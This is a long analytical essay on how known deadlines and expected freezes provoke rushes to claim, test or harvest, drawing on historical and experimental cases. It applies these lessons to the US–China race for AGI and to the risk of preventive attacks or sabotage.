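Hanson writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the mix of restraint and recklessness among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Rules would have to be in place early, for a reason Hanson gave in a 1998 mailing-list message about his model. Settlers in the model already travel as fast as they can sustain, so if someone breaks the rules and slips ahead, catching them becomes roughly exponentially harder as their lead grows.

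## Rushes before a known cut-off date

The race for unclaimed minerals would become more urgent if East and West knew exactly when it would end. Suppose that in year three they sign a treaty under which each will permanently keep whatever part of the inner solar system it holds at the end of year ten. The treaty might prevent a war in year eleven, but both governments would also know how long they had left to claim more. Ceasefires, arms treaties and regulations have often set a date after which a rule fixes what each party may hold or do, and these cases are the closest historical equivalent to a freeze that everyone expects.

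### How a known ending undermines restraint

Suppose East and West have promised not to interfere with each other's mining ships. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each can deter cheating by threatening to punish it later. In the final year before the cut-off, there is no later year for punishment, so both have reason to cheat. But if both will cheat in the final year anyway, keeping the promise the year before won't prevent it, so they have reason to cheat then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier year, so neither side has a reason to keep the promise even at the start.

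A freeze resembles a last round only if it ends the power to retaliate. If strong defences protected every holding after year ten, West could not take back minerals that East had seized in year nine. But West could still refuse to trade with East or break some other agreement, and that prospect might restrain East.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether people behave differently when they know which round is the last. 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a prisoner's dilemma for money and changed partners after every game. With one set of payoffs, each player earned 65 points in a round if both cooperated and 35 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 100.

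In half of the sessions, the students knew that each game would last one, two or four rounds. In the other half, the roll of a die after each round decided whether the game continued, with the odds set to give the same expected lengths. The table compares the four-round games with the random ones that lasted four rounds on average. It leaves out the first three games each student played under each set of rules, when many were still learning.

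| Round | Players cooperating, known ending | Players cooperating, random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

When players knew that the fourth round was the last, they cooperated about as rarely as players who met only once. They also cooperated less from the beginning, which suggests that some of them were thinking ahead to the end. With a random ending, players cooperated as often in the fourth round as the others had in the first.

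Still, about a third of the players cooperated at first in the four-round games, where backward induction predicts no cooperation. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked at whether such cooperation disappears as people gain experience. They re-analysed five earlier experiments with known endings, including Dal Bó's, and ran a new one in which students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds.

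Players gradually learned to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat from then on. With experience, that round slowly came earlier, as backward induction predicts. In the eight-round games with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent. Among pairs in those games that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. In the four-round games with the least favourable payoffs, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20 percent.

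The length of the game mattered because someone who cooperates until cheated risks being cheated only once, however long the game is, but can enjoy more rounds of cooperation in a longer one. With the favourable payoffs, this strategy does better than always cheating in a four-round game if the partner has at least a 42 percent chance of playing it too. In an eight-round game, the required chance falls to 19 percent. By this reasoning, a cut-off date ten years away need not ruin relations between East and West immediately, but the danger should grow as the date approaches.

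In both experiments, though, the final round was worth no more than any other. The final move before a freeze could be worth far more because its result would be permanent, so cooperation might break down earlier than it did in the laboratory.

Governments may also be unsure when a freeze will come. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible again in theory. This could help East and West if fear of retaliation is what keeps them cooperating. It would help much less if each side could keep whatever it took, because each would then have no reason to wait for an uncertain deadline and might act early to be safe.

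### Land seized before two ceasefires

The Paris Peace Accords, which the warring parties signed on 27 January 1973, set a ceasefire in South Vietnam for eight o'clock the next morning. Each side's troops would stay where they were. International observers would then arrive, and the communists expected them to confirm who controlled each area.

According to *The Second Civil War, 1973–1975* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, communist forces launched many small attacks shortly before the signing to seize hamlets and block roads. The Americans called this "Landgrab 73". Time's *South Viet Nam*, an article from the weeks before the ceasefire, reports that the South Vietnamese government had also been preparing. President Nguyen Van Thieu had ordered more than a million flags when a deal seemed close in October. He had also sent 5,000 officer cadets into the countryside and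 dispersed soldiers to keep the communists out of contested hamlets.

Both armies also tried to seize larger targets. A few hours before the deadline, South Vietnamese marines broke through the northern lines and captured the small port of Cua Viet, but North Vietnamese troops drove them out. On the day of the ceasefire, the North Vietnamese took another port, Sa Huynh, and lost it after almost a month of heavy fighting.

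The communists gained almost nothing from the hamlets. South Vietnamese forces ignored the deadline and had retaken all of them by 7 February, with heavy casualties on both sides. At the ceasefire the government held about 75 percent of the territory and 85 percent of the population, according to *Cease-fire goes into effect* (2009), a page by the editors of HISTORY.com. A last-minute grab is worthwhile only if the deadline stops the other side from taking the land back.

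The accords were also expected to restrict weapons deliveries, so the United States rushed about 105,000 short tons of equipment, including hundreds of aircraft, to South Vietnam between 23 October and 12 December 1972. North Vietnam was also sending large quantities south, but Le Gro's *Vietnam*, a US Army history, attributes those shipments to the need to replace losses from the 1972 offensive. North Vietnam had little reason to beat the deadline because it did not intend to obey the restrictions. Whether a party rushes before a deadline can therefore indicate whether it expects to follow the rule.

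The fighting over the hamlets may have helped destroy the ceasefire. In March 1973 Le Duan, North Vietnam's party leader, told the Politburo that the South had massively violated the accords. According to the Cambridge chapter, this was partly true, since the South had fought past the deadline to recover what the communists had just seized. In May the Politburo voted to return to war. The chapter also portrays Le Duan as determined to conquer the South in any case, so the violations probably helped him argue for war more than they caused it.

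The last weeks of the Korean War followed a similar pattern. The two sides had agreed that the demarcation line would follow the front, and by June 1953 they had settled most other questions. Chinese forces attacked that month, and on 13 July they launched their largest offensive in two years, against South Korean divisions holding a bulge in the line near Kumsong. They pushed the front back several miles, and counterattacks recovered only part of the ground before the armistice on 27 July. The fighting in those weeks caused tens of thousands of casualties.

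Besides gaining land, China wanted to punish the army of the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, who on 18 June had released about 27,000 prisoners of war in an attempt to wreck the talks. It also wanted to show him what continuing the war would cost, and to finish with a visible victory. It might have attacked even if the line had already been fixed. But as a land grab, the Korean rush did succeed, unlike the Vietnamese one. The attackers kept ground that they would otherwise have had to leave to South Korea, and the line has hardly moved in more than seventy years.

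### Nuclear tests before a ban

A cut-off date can also limit what countries can learn. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, would prevent its members from learning more about their weapons through test explosions, so a country that still needed test data had to collect it before the ban applied.

France had stopped testing in 1992. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of up to eight tests. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to check a new warhead and partly to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. The tests led to riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French goods in several countries. After the series ended, France signed the treaty.

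China carried out two nuclear tests a year from 1994 to 1996, so it did not speed up much as the test-ban treaty approached. It mainly refused to stop before it had finished its programme, although the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped and Japan suspended most of its grant aid in protest. China announced a moratorium after its last test, on 29 July 1996.

An earlier deadline produced a much clearer rush. The United States carried out 77 nuclear tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, and 37 of them took place in the seven weeks before a moratorium began on 31 October. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by testing again in September 1961, so the advantage the United States had rushed to gain lasted less than three years.

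These tests were grabs rather than attacks. They took nothing from anyone else, and no government threatened war to stop them. A state wanting to improve its position before a freeze might find research and testing attractive for the same reasons, although a rival could respond differently if it expected the results to weaken it permanently.

### Logging and fishing before new rules

Wars and treaties are too few and too varied to show how much a deadline changes behaviour. Land regulation offers better data because thousands of owners face different risks under the same law.

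The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage the habitat of a protected species living on their land, but doesn't restrict them if the land is merely suitable for the species. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird, nests in old pines, so a forest owner can keep it away by cutting the trees before they are old enough. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites estimates that protecting a single colony cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales.

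"Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act" uses data on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. It measures the risk of logging restrictions by the number of woodpecker colonies nearby, and adjusts for the age, species and value of the trees. With no colonies within 15 miles, owners had a 44.1 percent chance of harvesting a 50-year-old stand during the period. With 171 colonies within that distance, the chance was 50.9 percent.

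Owners in high-risk areas also cut their trees two or three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes while most made none. Ben Cone, for example, began cutting his trees when they were 40 years old instead of 80.

They estimate that owners cut an extra 5,000 to 15,000 acres to avoid the law. That is at most about 1.6 percent of the southern coastal plain's pine forest that was old enough for the birds, but about 5 percent where the birds were most common. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear the whole stand. *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (Byl 2015) estimated that having woodpeckers nearby made owners 25 percent more likely to harvest mature pines. The effect is well supported, but most owners apparently did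 not respond to the threat.

These owners didn't know when, or whether, a restriction would come. A specific announcement can produce a faster reaction. When the government told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, in 2006 that it was looking for woodpecker habitat to protect, landowners responded by felling mature pines, as Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes. In 1999 the state's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally would in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

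When a government divides a fishery's total catch among boats, it often bases each boat's share on what it caught in certain earlier years. If boat owners know that this year will count, they have a reason to catch more than is profitable. Suppose each extra tonne loses an owner $500 but brings the right to catch another tonne every year, at an annual profit of $100. At a 5 percent discount rate, that right is worth $2,000, so the owner should accept the loss. Every other owner has the same incentive, and the extra fishing can deplete the stock that the quotas are meant to protect.

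It is harder to measure how much fishing is done to secure future quota. In a fishery without quotas, boats already compete to catch fish before others do, so their catches look much the same whether they want the fish or the quota. Fishery managers have still taken the problem seriously enough to design rules against it.

### Why nobody rushed to claim Antarctica

All these cases are on record because people noticed a rush, so they can't show how common rushes are. Deadlines that passed quietly attract much less attention. The Antarctic Treaty is a useful comparison because it froze territorial claims over an entire continent.

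By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In May 1958 the United States invited eleven other countries to negotiate a treaty, and made clear in the invitation that the treaty would freeze the legal status quo. The twelve countries signed on 1 December 1959.

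They therefore had about a year and a half to claim more land. A large sector facing the Pacific, roughly 15 percent of the continent, had no claimant. Nobody claimed it during that time, and it remains unclaimed.

One likely reason is that the land was worth little at the time, since nobody could mine it profitably and even a small base was expensive to supply. A last-minute claim would also have had little legal value. The treaty did not confirm anyone's ownership. It barred new claims, provided that nothing done under it would strengthen old ones, and left each country free to keep rejecting the others' claims. The United States and the Soviet Union already rejected claims that dated back decades and would hardly have accepted one from 1959.

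An informal agreement had also weakened the link between activity in Antarctica and ownership of it before the treaty talks began. Countries taking part in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, agreed that their scientific work there would not affect anyone's claims. The Soviet Union could therefore build stations in the sector Australia claimed without Australia treating them as an invasion.

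But there had been something of a rush earlier, in the 1940s, when Britain, Argentina and Chile set up rival bases, and even post offices, to support their claims. The Geophysical Year then gave countries a different reason to build. The twelve countries that negotiated the treaty were the ones whose scientists had worked in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year, so a research station helped a country get a place at the talks, though it did not earn the country any land.

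East and West could not rely on indifference to prevent a rush, because the minerals they want would be very valuable. They could copy the other feature of the Antarctic case by making clear in advance that neither would recognise a last-minute claim. That would work better against a claim that existed only on paper than against one that a fleet of mining ships could defend.

None of the freezes in this history was permanent. The Vietnamese ceasefire ended in the conquest of the South in 1975. The test-ban treaty had not entered into force three decades after it opened for signature. Even the Antarctic Treaty lets its members amend it. Some of those who rushed must have known that their gains might not last. A government willing to fight for land it might soon lose could do much more for land it expected to keep permanently.

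That reasoning applies only to those who thought about the long run. A landowner worried about next year's timber sale, or a general who wanted a victory before the ceasefire, might have acted the same way whether the rule was going to last ten years or forever. The historical cases show that known deadlines can cause rushes, but they can't be used to estimate how much larger a rush before a permanent freeze would be.

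### Baselines set before the announcement

The simplest way to remove the reward for rushing is to base each party's share on what it held before it knew about the deadline. In the fishing example, if each owner's quota depends on catches from two years ago, an extra tonne this year costs the owner $500 and brings no additional quota.

In December 1991, the regional fishery council approved individual quotas for Alaska's halibut fishery, based on catches between 1984 and 1990. The quotas took effect in 1995, so boats had more than three years' notice, but catching more in those years did not earn them a larger share. American fishery councils also publish "control dates" when they begin to consider limits, as a warning that later catches may not count. These warnings don't bind the councils, so owners who expect a council to count later catches anyway still have some reason to catch more.

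The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies the same principle to weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968, but it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country could not gain that status by rushing to test a bomb as the treaty neared completion. The cut-off date did not prevent countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, however. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and became a nuclear power outside the treaty.

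Negotiators in Korea tried a temporary baseline long before the final offensive. On 27 November 1951 they agreed that the existing front would become the demarcation line if they signed an armistice within thirty days. Either army would have had to return any ground it took during that time. The ground fighting died down, but the talks stalled, and when the thirty days ran out the line was open to change again. The agreement had removed the reward for taking ground, but an army could still gain by strengthening its defences, and American commanders later complained that the communists had used the lull to dig in.

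Baselines can also reduce the fear of future restrictions. Under the Safe Harbor programme, which began in North Carolina in 1995, landowners have to maintain the number of woodpeckers counted on their property when they join. If more birds arrive, owners can remove the extra habitat after giving officials 60 days to try to move the birds, according to News From The States. Old pines therefore no longer put owners at risk of additional restrictions.

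Byl (2019), in *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act*, found that joining the Safe Harbor programme was associated with a fall of 7 to 13 percentage points in harvesting. Owners who joined may have been less inclined to cut their trees anyway, although Byl compared similar properties to reduce this problem. Lueck and Michael (2004), in the draft paper *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, found little sign of early logging between 1993 and 1997. By then the government had relaxed its enforcement and launched Safe Harbor. They caution that their data for those years had less detail about the trees, which could also explain the result.

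Choosing a baseline can itself cause a dispute. In the earlier example where East's share of output falls from 90 percent to 50, East would want the earliest possible baseline and West would want a late one. If either learned that talks were likely, it might start claiming minerals before they began. And if governments expected backdated rules, they would have a reason to build up their holdings even when no rule was under discussion. An early date reduces this problem, but it may be hard to establish what each side held then, and a party that had barely started would have little reason to accept that date.

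Backdating also requires a rule that determines who keeps what. In a fishery, the government can refuse to count last year's catch. If strong defences froze the holdings of East and West, no authority could disregard what they had taken at the last minute. Minerals that East took on the final day would be as secure as those it had held for years, unless the two sides had agreed to return anything seized after an earlier date and could enforce that agreement.

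## The race for advanced AI as a test of the argument

No government has yet had to respond to a freeze it expected to be permanent. The closest current case is the competition between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some analysts think the first country to build it could become so strong that no other country could catch up. A government that believed this about a rival would be in West's position, with perhaps a few years left to act.

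Power would freeze here because one country dominated the others, though technology might still be advancing quickly. West would then have to fear conquest as well as a permanently smaller share.

### How long a lead in AI might last

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which the leader in AI can eventually consolidate its advantage indefinitely. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that during very rapid progress, a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and far more capable systems. The leader might then develop cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, or machines that make the rival's battlefield information worthless. If this view is right, the race would end with the balance of power permanently frozen.

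Other writers expect any lead to be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that the gap between rivals matters more than how advanced the leader's AI is. A very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose AI is only slightly worse. The leader may also struggle to keep its lead, because AI companies are unlikely to be secure enough soon to stop a determined government from stealing their work. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries that lose the initial race to advanced AI could still take the lead later.

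In Sytsma's simulations, a lead was much more likely to become extreme if AI could speed up its own progress. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be starting to do this, because coding agents have become so important in building new AI systems.

A laggard that expects to catch up has less to fear. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, it would need to trust a leader's pledge of restraint only until the strategic situation changed. A laggard that expected a permanent freeze would have to trust the pledge for ever.

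### When an AI race could lead to an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. Their framework, developed at the research organisation RAND, has four variables. In his newsletter issue *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes them from the final report. The table shows roughly how each one affects the risk.

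| Variable | Attack more likely | Attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military lead | Leaders expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armed forces |
| Whether an attack would work | Progress depends on a few large data centres | Developers have dispersed, hardened and duplicated their data centres |
| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects to keep the fighting limited | The attacker expects a general war |
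| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect a stronger rival to attack or make extreme demands | Leaders expect a stronger rival to leave them alone |

An attack makes most sense if everything in the middle column is true at once. That may help explain why Burdette and Demelash judge that the absolute probability of war is low. The conditions also tend to conflict. A rival able to inflict the worst harm in the last row could usually retaliate hard, which increases the attacker's expected losses in the third row.

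Only the first row concerns permanence. The RAND report finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect that whichever country reaches AGI first will quickly gain a lasting advantage. Clark explains that if AI spreads slowly, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

All of this depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Clark sees an uncomfortable choice for people who advise governments, because officials who understand how powerful AGI might be can prepare for it but are also more likely to consider attacking a rival over it.

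Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. The revised report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this finding from war to preventive attacks in general. The state that is behind has more to fear, but it has to act on a forecast, while a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do.

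The bargaining model supports the same conclusion. Suppose East has AGI and a 0.9 chance of winning a war this year. Next year West will have AGI too, and the chances will be even from then on. If war permanently costs each side 0.05 of the prize every year, East can expect 0.85 of the prize a year from fighting now. Peace would give it at most an average of 0.5545 a year, even if West hands over everything this year and afterwards takes the worst terms it would accept rather than fight. So if a lead is temporary, the laggard has a reason to wait, but the leader has a reason to attack before the lead ends.

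The United States let its atomic monopoly end without attacking, so this incentive does not always lead to an attack. The result also depends on the assumption that war does little damage. If East would permanently lose more than 0.4 of the prize to retaliation, it would do better to share equally with West for ever.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals could keep one another from seeking dominance through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that once states understand what advanced AI means for their security, each will sabotage any rival project that threatens to leave it powerless. A government that expects this has little reason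 to start such a project.

The sabotage could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks. If these failed, a state might bomb the data centres, and in dire circumstances it might threaten targets unrelated to AI. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, calls attacks on rival AI projects "maiming attacks". The post advises the United States against a secret crash programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would easily find its data centres and destroy them.

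MAIM needs good intelligence as well as a credible threat. As in Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war, the threat would keep the peace only if West could see what East was building.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their main objections are that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of them, repeats these objections.

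The last objection seems especially strong. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, it had one target and a recognisable threshold to enforce. AI, by contrast, improves through a series of new models, each somewhat better than the last. If East's lead grew by one month every quarter, it would reach 20 months after five years, though no single quarter's gain would justify a war. West would have to choose a limit in advance and convince East that it would fight over the small step that crossed it.

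How much each side can learn about the other is more open to dispute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American projects closely, because American developers probably can't keep its spies out. But governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and existing measures of them are often inaccurate. China could learn from a stolen model what American AI can do now, but much less about what it will be able to do in a year.

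China might also draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If they remain sceptical, China may have no interest in sabotaging American projects. MAIM would then fail to deter the United States, but China would also be less likely to launch a preventive attack.

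The proposal also conflicts with RAND's advice about data centres. MAIM works only if sabotage can succeed, so each side's projects have to stay vulnerable. Burdette and Demelash recommend making data centres harder to destroy, so that attacking them is less attractive. Protection would probably be safer than vulnerability once it was in place, but building it could take years, and a rival that saw the work under way might strike before it was finished.

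Fear of losing relative power is only one motive for sabotage. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to superintelligence could end with humans losing control of the AI. West might therefore bomb East's data centres to prevent a catastrophe, just as it would bomb a laboratory about to release a deadly virus. Such an attack might look the same from outside as one motivated by fear of losing power, but it would be little evidence of how governments respond to a freeze in relative power.

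### Nuclear weapons and the value of a lead

The harm a country risks by attacking and the gains from dominating AI both depend heavily on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies much of the theory of preventive war, thinks it will. He makes the case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

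Fearon argues that AI could free a country from the fear of nuclear retaliation only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons, all at about the same time. Thousands of things could go wrong, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If an attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that at least one survived. With a 99 percent chance per weapon, that figure would rise to about 87 percent.

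A cyberattack might avoid this problem by disabling the enemy's whole command system at once. But Fearon expects countries to disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks as the threat grows. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government.

A perfect defence faces even greater obstacles. The weaker side could add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also do without missiles by smuggling small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

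Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth matters against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it far too dangerous. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

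If this is right, a government that loses the AI race would not need to fear conquest. West could keep its territory and independence with 10 percent of the two states' output. It would be in something like Eisenhower's position, facing a relative loss it could survive. But a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed East might destroy West.

Nuclear weapons would do less to prevent a grab. Fearon's argument is about taking territory from a nuclear-armed state, or coercing it over interests it considers vital. East could claim most of the solar system without touching anything West owns. West could threaten nuclear war to stop it, but East might doubt that West would risk its cities over asteroids nobody was using yet.

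It is also unclear how long Fearon's countermeasures would keep working, since they assume that the weaker side can keep adapting as the threats change. That assumption seems reasonable over a few years, especially since a new AI-designed weapon would take time to build and deploy, but it is less certain if the rival stayed far ahead for decades. Fearon also remarks that we can't usefully define superintelligence because we can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

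### What leaders might wrongly believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that the true effects of AGI matter less for deterrence and stability than what leaders believe those effects will be. That would include a government's mistaken belief that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Mueller and Fearon can both be correct. Fearon's reasoning is a good argument against a preventive attack, but it will stop one only if the leaders involved accept it. Fearon also allows that better first-strike weapons could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side might attack preemptively if it feared that the other was about to use them.

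Mueller also describes attacks that are much less risky than an open strike on a nuclear power, such as corrupting a rival's models, sabotaging its electricity supply, or assassinating or bribing its researchers. Deterrence normally works partly by making an attack unlikely to succeed, but that may not discourage an attacker who has little to lose. The victim might also not know whom to retaliate against. Fearon's argument makes invasion look irrational, but it applies less well to deniable sabotage.

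Suppose West has a 10 percent chance of delaying East by a year, and each year of delay is worth 4 units to West. The attempt is then worth 0.4 units on average. If making it sets West back 0.1 units and East will never find out, West should try. If it has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that would leave West 100 units worse off, West should not. Covert attacks are therefore most tempting to governments that are confident they can control the consequences, though that confidence can also be mistaken.

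A country that is behind might also prefer to let the leader go first. Mueller suggests that China could expect the United States to reach AGI first but believe that China would put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then hurt China by slowing the research it hoped to copy. This reasoning holds only if China expects to catch up. If China instead believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate permanently, it would see the same American progress as a threat.

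### Would faster progress be safer?

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether governments should want the race to end quickly. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals have and tend to assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter transition would leave less time for such crises. She adds that once AGI existed, governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid some misunderstandings.

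Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous. Competition leads companies and governments to neglect safety, and automated weapons could escalate a clash before anyone had time to intervene. The Cold War rivals developed their ideas about deterrence over many years, but leaders in a fast AI race might believe they had only weeks or months before a rival's lead became irreversible. Brundage calls the likely result preemptive war, but the attack he describes would be preventive, because its aim is to stop a rival from gaining a future capability.

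The two also begin from different forecasts. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Events since then have been closer to Brundage's forecast, so how to manage a fast transition may matter more than whether to choose a fast or slow one.

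Whether speed makes war less likely overall depends on how much it raises the annual risk. A 2 percent annual risk over 20 years gives a cumulative risk of about 33 percent. Over three years, a 10 percent annual risk gives 27 percent, but a 15 percent annual risk gives 39 percent. Nobody knows the annual risks well enough to settle the question this way.

Bargaining theory gives some support to both Brundage and Kreps. A slow shift in power is easier to settle peacefully, which favours Brundage. But uncertainty about what a rival is building can also cause war, which favours Kreps, provided that fast progress reduces that uncertainty. Her argument assumes that governments can follow one another's test results and use of computing power. She admits that a state that opens up may lose ground to one that does not. If rival states race in secret, the transition could be both fast and hard to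 observe.

Uncertainty may also discourage an attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that leaders may hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or close a danger is. A government considering war with a nuclear power would probably want better evidence than one considering a cyberattack.

### What governments and their advisers have done so far

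Rendall and colleagues doubted that an AI race would lead to preventive war, partly because of official disbelief, but that disbelief may be weakening. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that a congressional commission had already recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. However, a slogan is poor evidence that anyone expects power to freeze permanently. They also say that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

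Even a government that takes superintelligence seriously might find an attack hard to justify. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Data centres have many ordinary uses, unlike the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which had an obvious military purpose. They do worry about visible self-improvement by a rival's AI and about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States might fight over the island anyway, and an AI race would give both more reason to care who controlled it.

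In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute much of the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner's lead will be "overwhelming and enduring". They advise the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI weapons. Their strategy aims to ensure that the United States can survive coming second, rather than to win the race or slow it down. That would also give the United States less reason to attack if it fell behind.

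Root (2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root uses game theory to model the race as a series of choices by the United States and China, and finds that the two tend to sabotage each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" makes matters worse. The model describes what governments would do if they reasoned in a particular way, so it isn't evidence that either of them does.

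Some advisers already want the United States to prepare for a possible preventive attack. Jacob Stokes is a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a report published shortly before Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in September 2026, Stokes considers what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough put China on course to reach AGI first. The options include diplomacy, stealing the technology, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China had built AGI. Stokes wants government agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such steps, and to consider the risk of a general war.

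William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the "height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them later. Stokes was outside the government and recommended only preparation, but the report shows that people in Washington now treat a preventive attack over AI as a subject for practical planning. The United States, which is contemplating such an attack, currently leads in AI and fears losing its lead.

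In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that states regard AI data centres as military targets, but Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to prevent a future shift in power. The breaches at AI companies that Brundage lists, at OpenAI in 2023 and Google in 2024, were thefts, which suit a laggard that still hopes to catch up.

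These events all took place while the United States was only months ahead of China, so they are evidence about how governments behave when a lead is small and may be temporary. The permanent freeze appears only in forecasts, models and contingency plans. The lack of a preventive attack so far is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it became convinced that a freeze was coming.

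The two governments have also started to talk about AI. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

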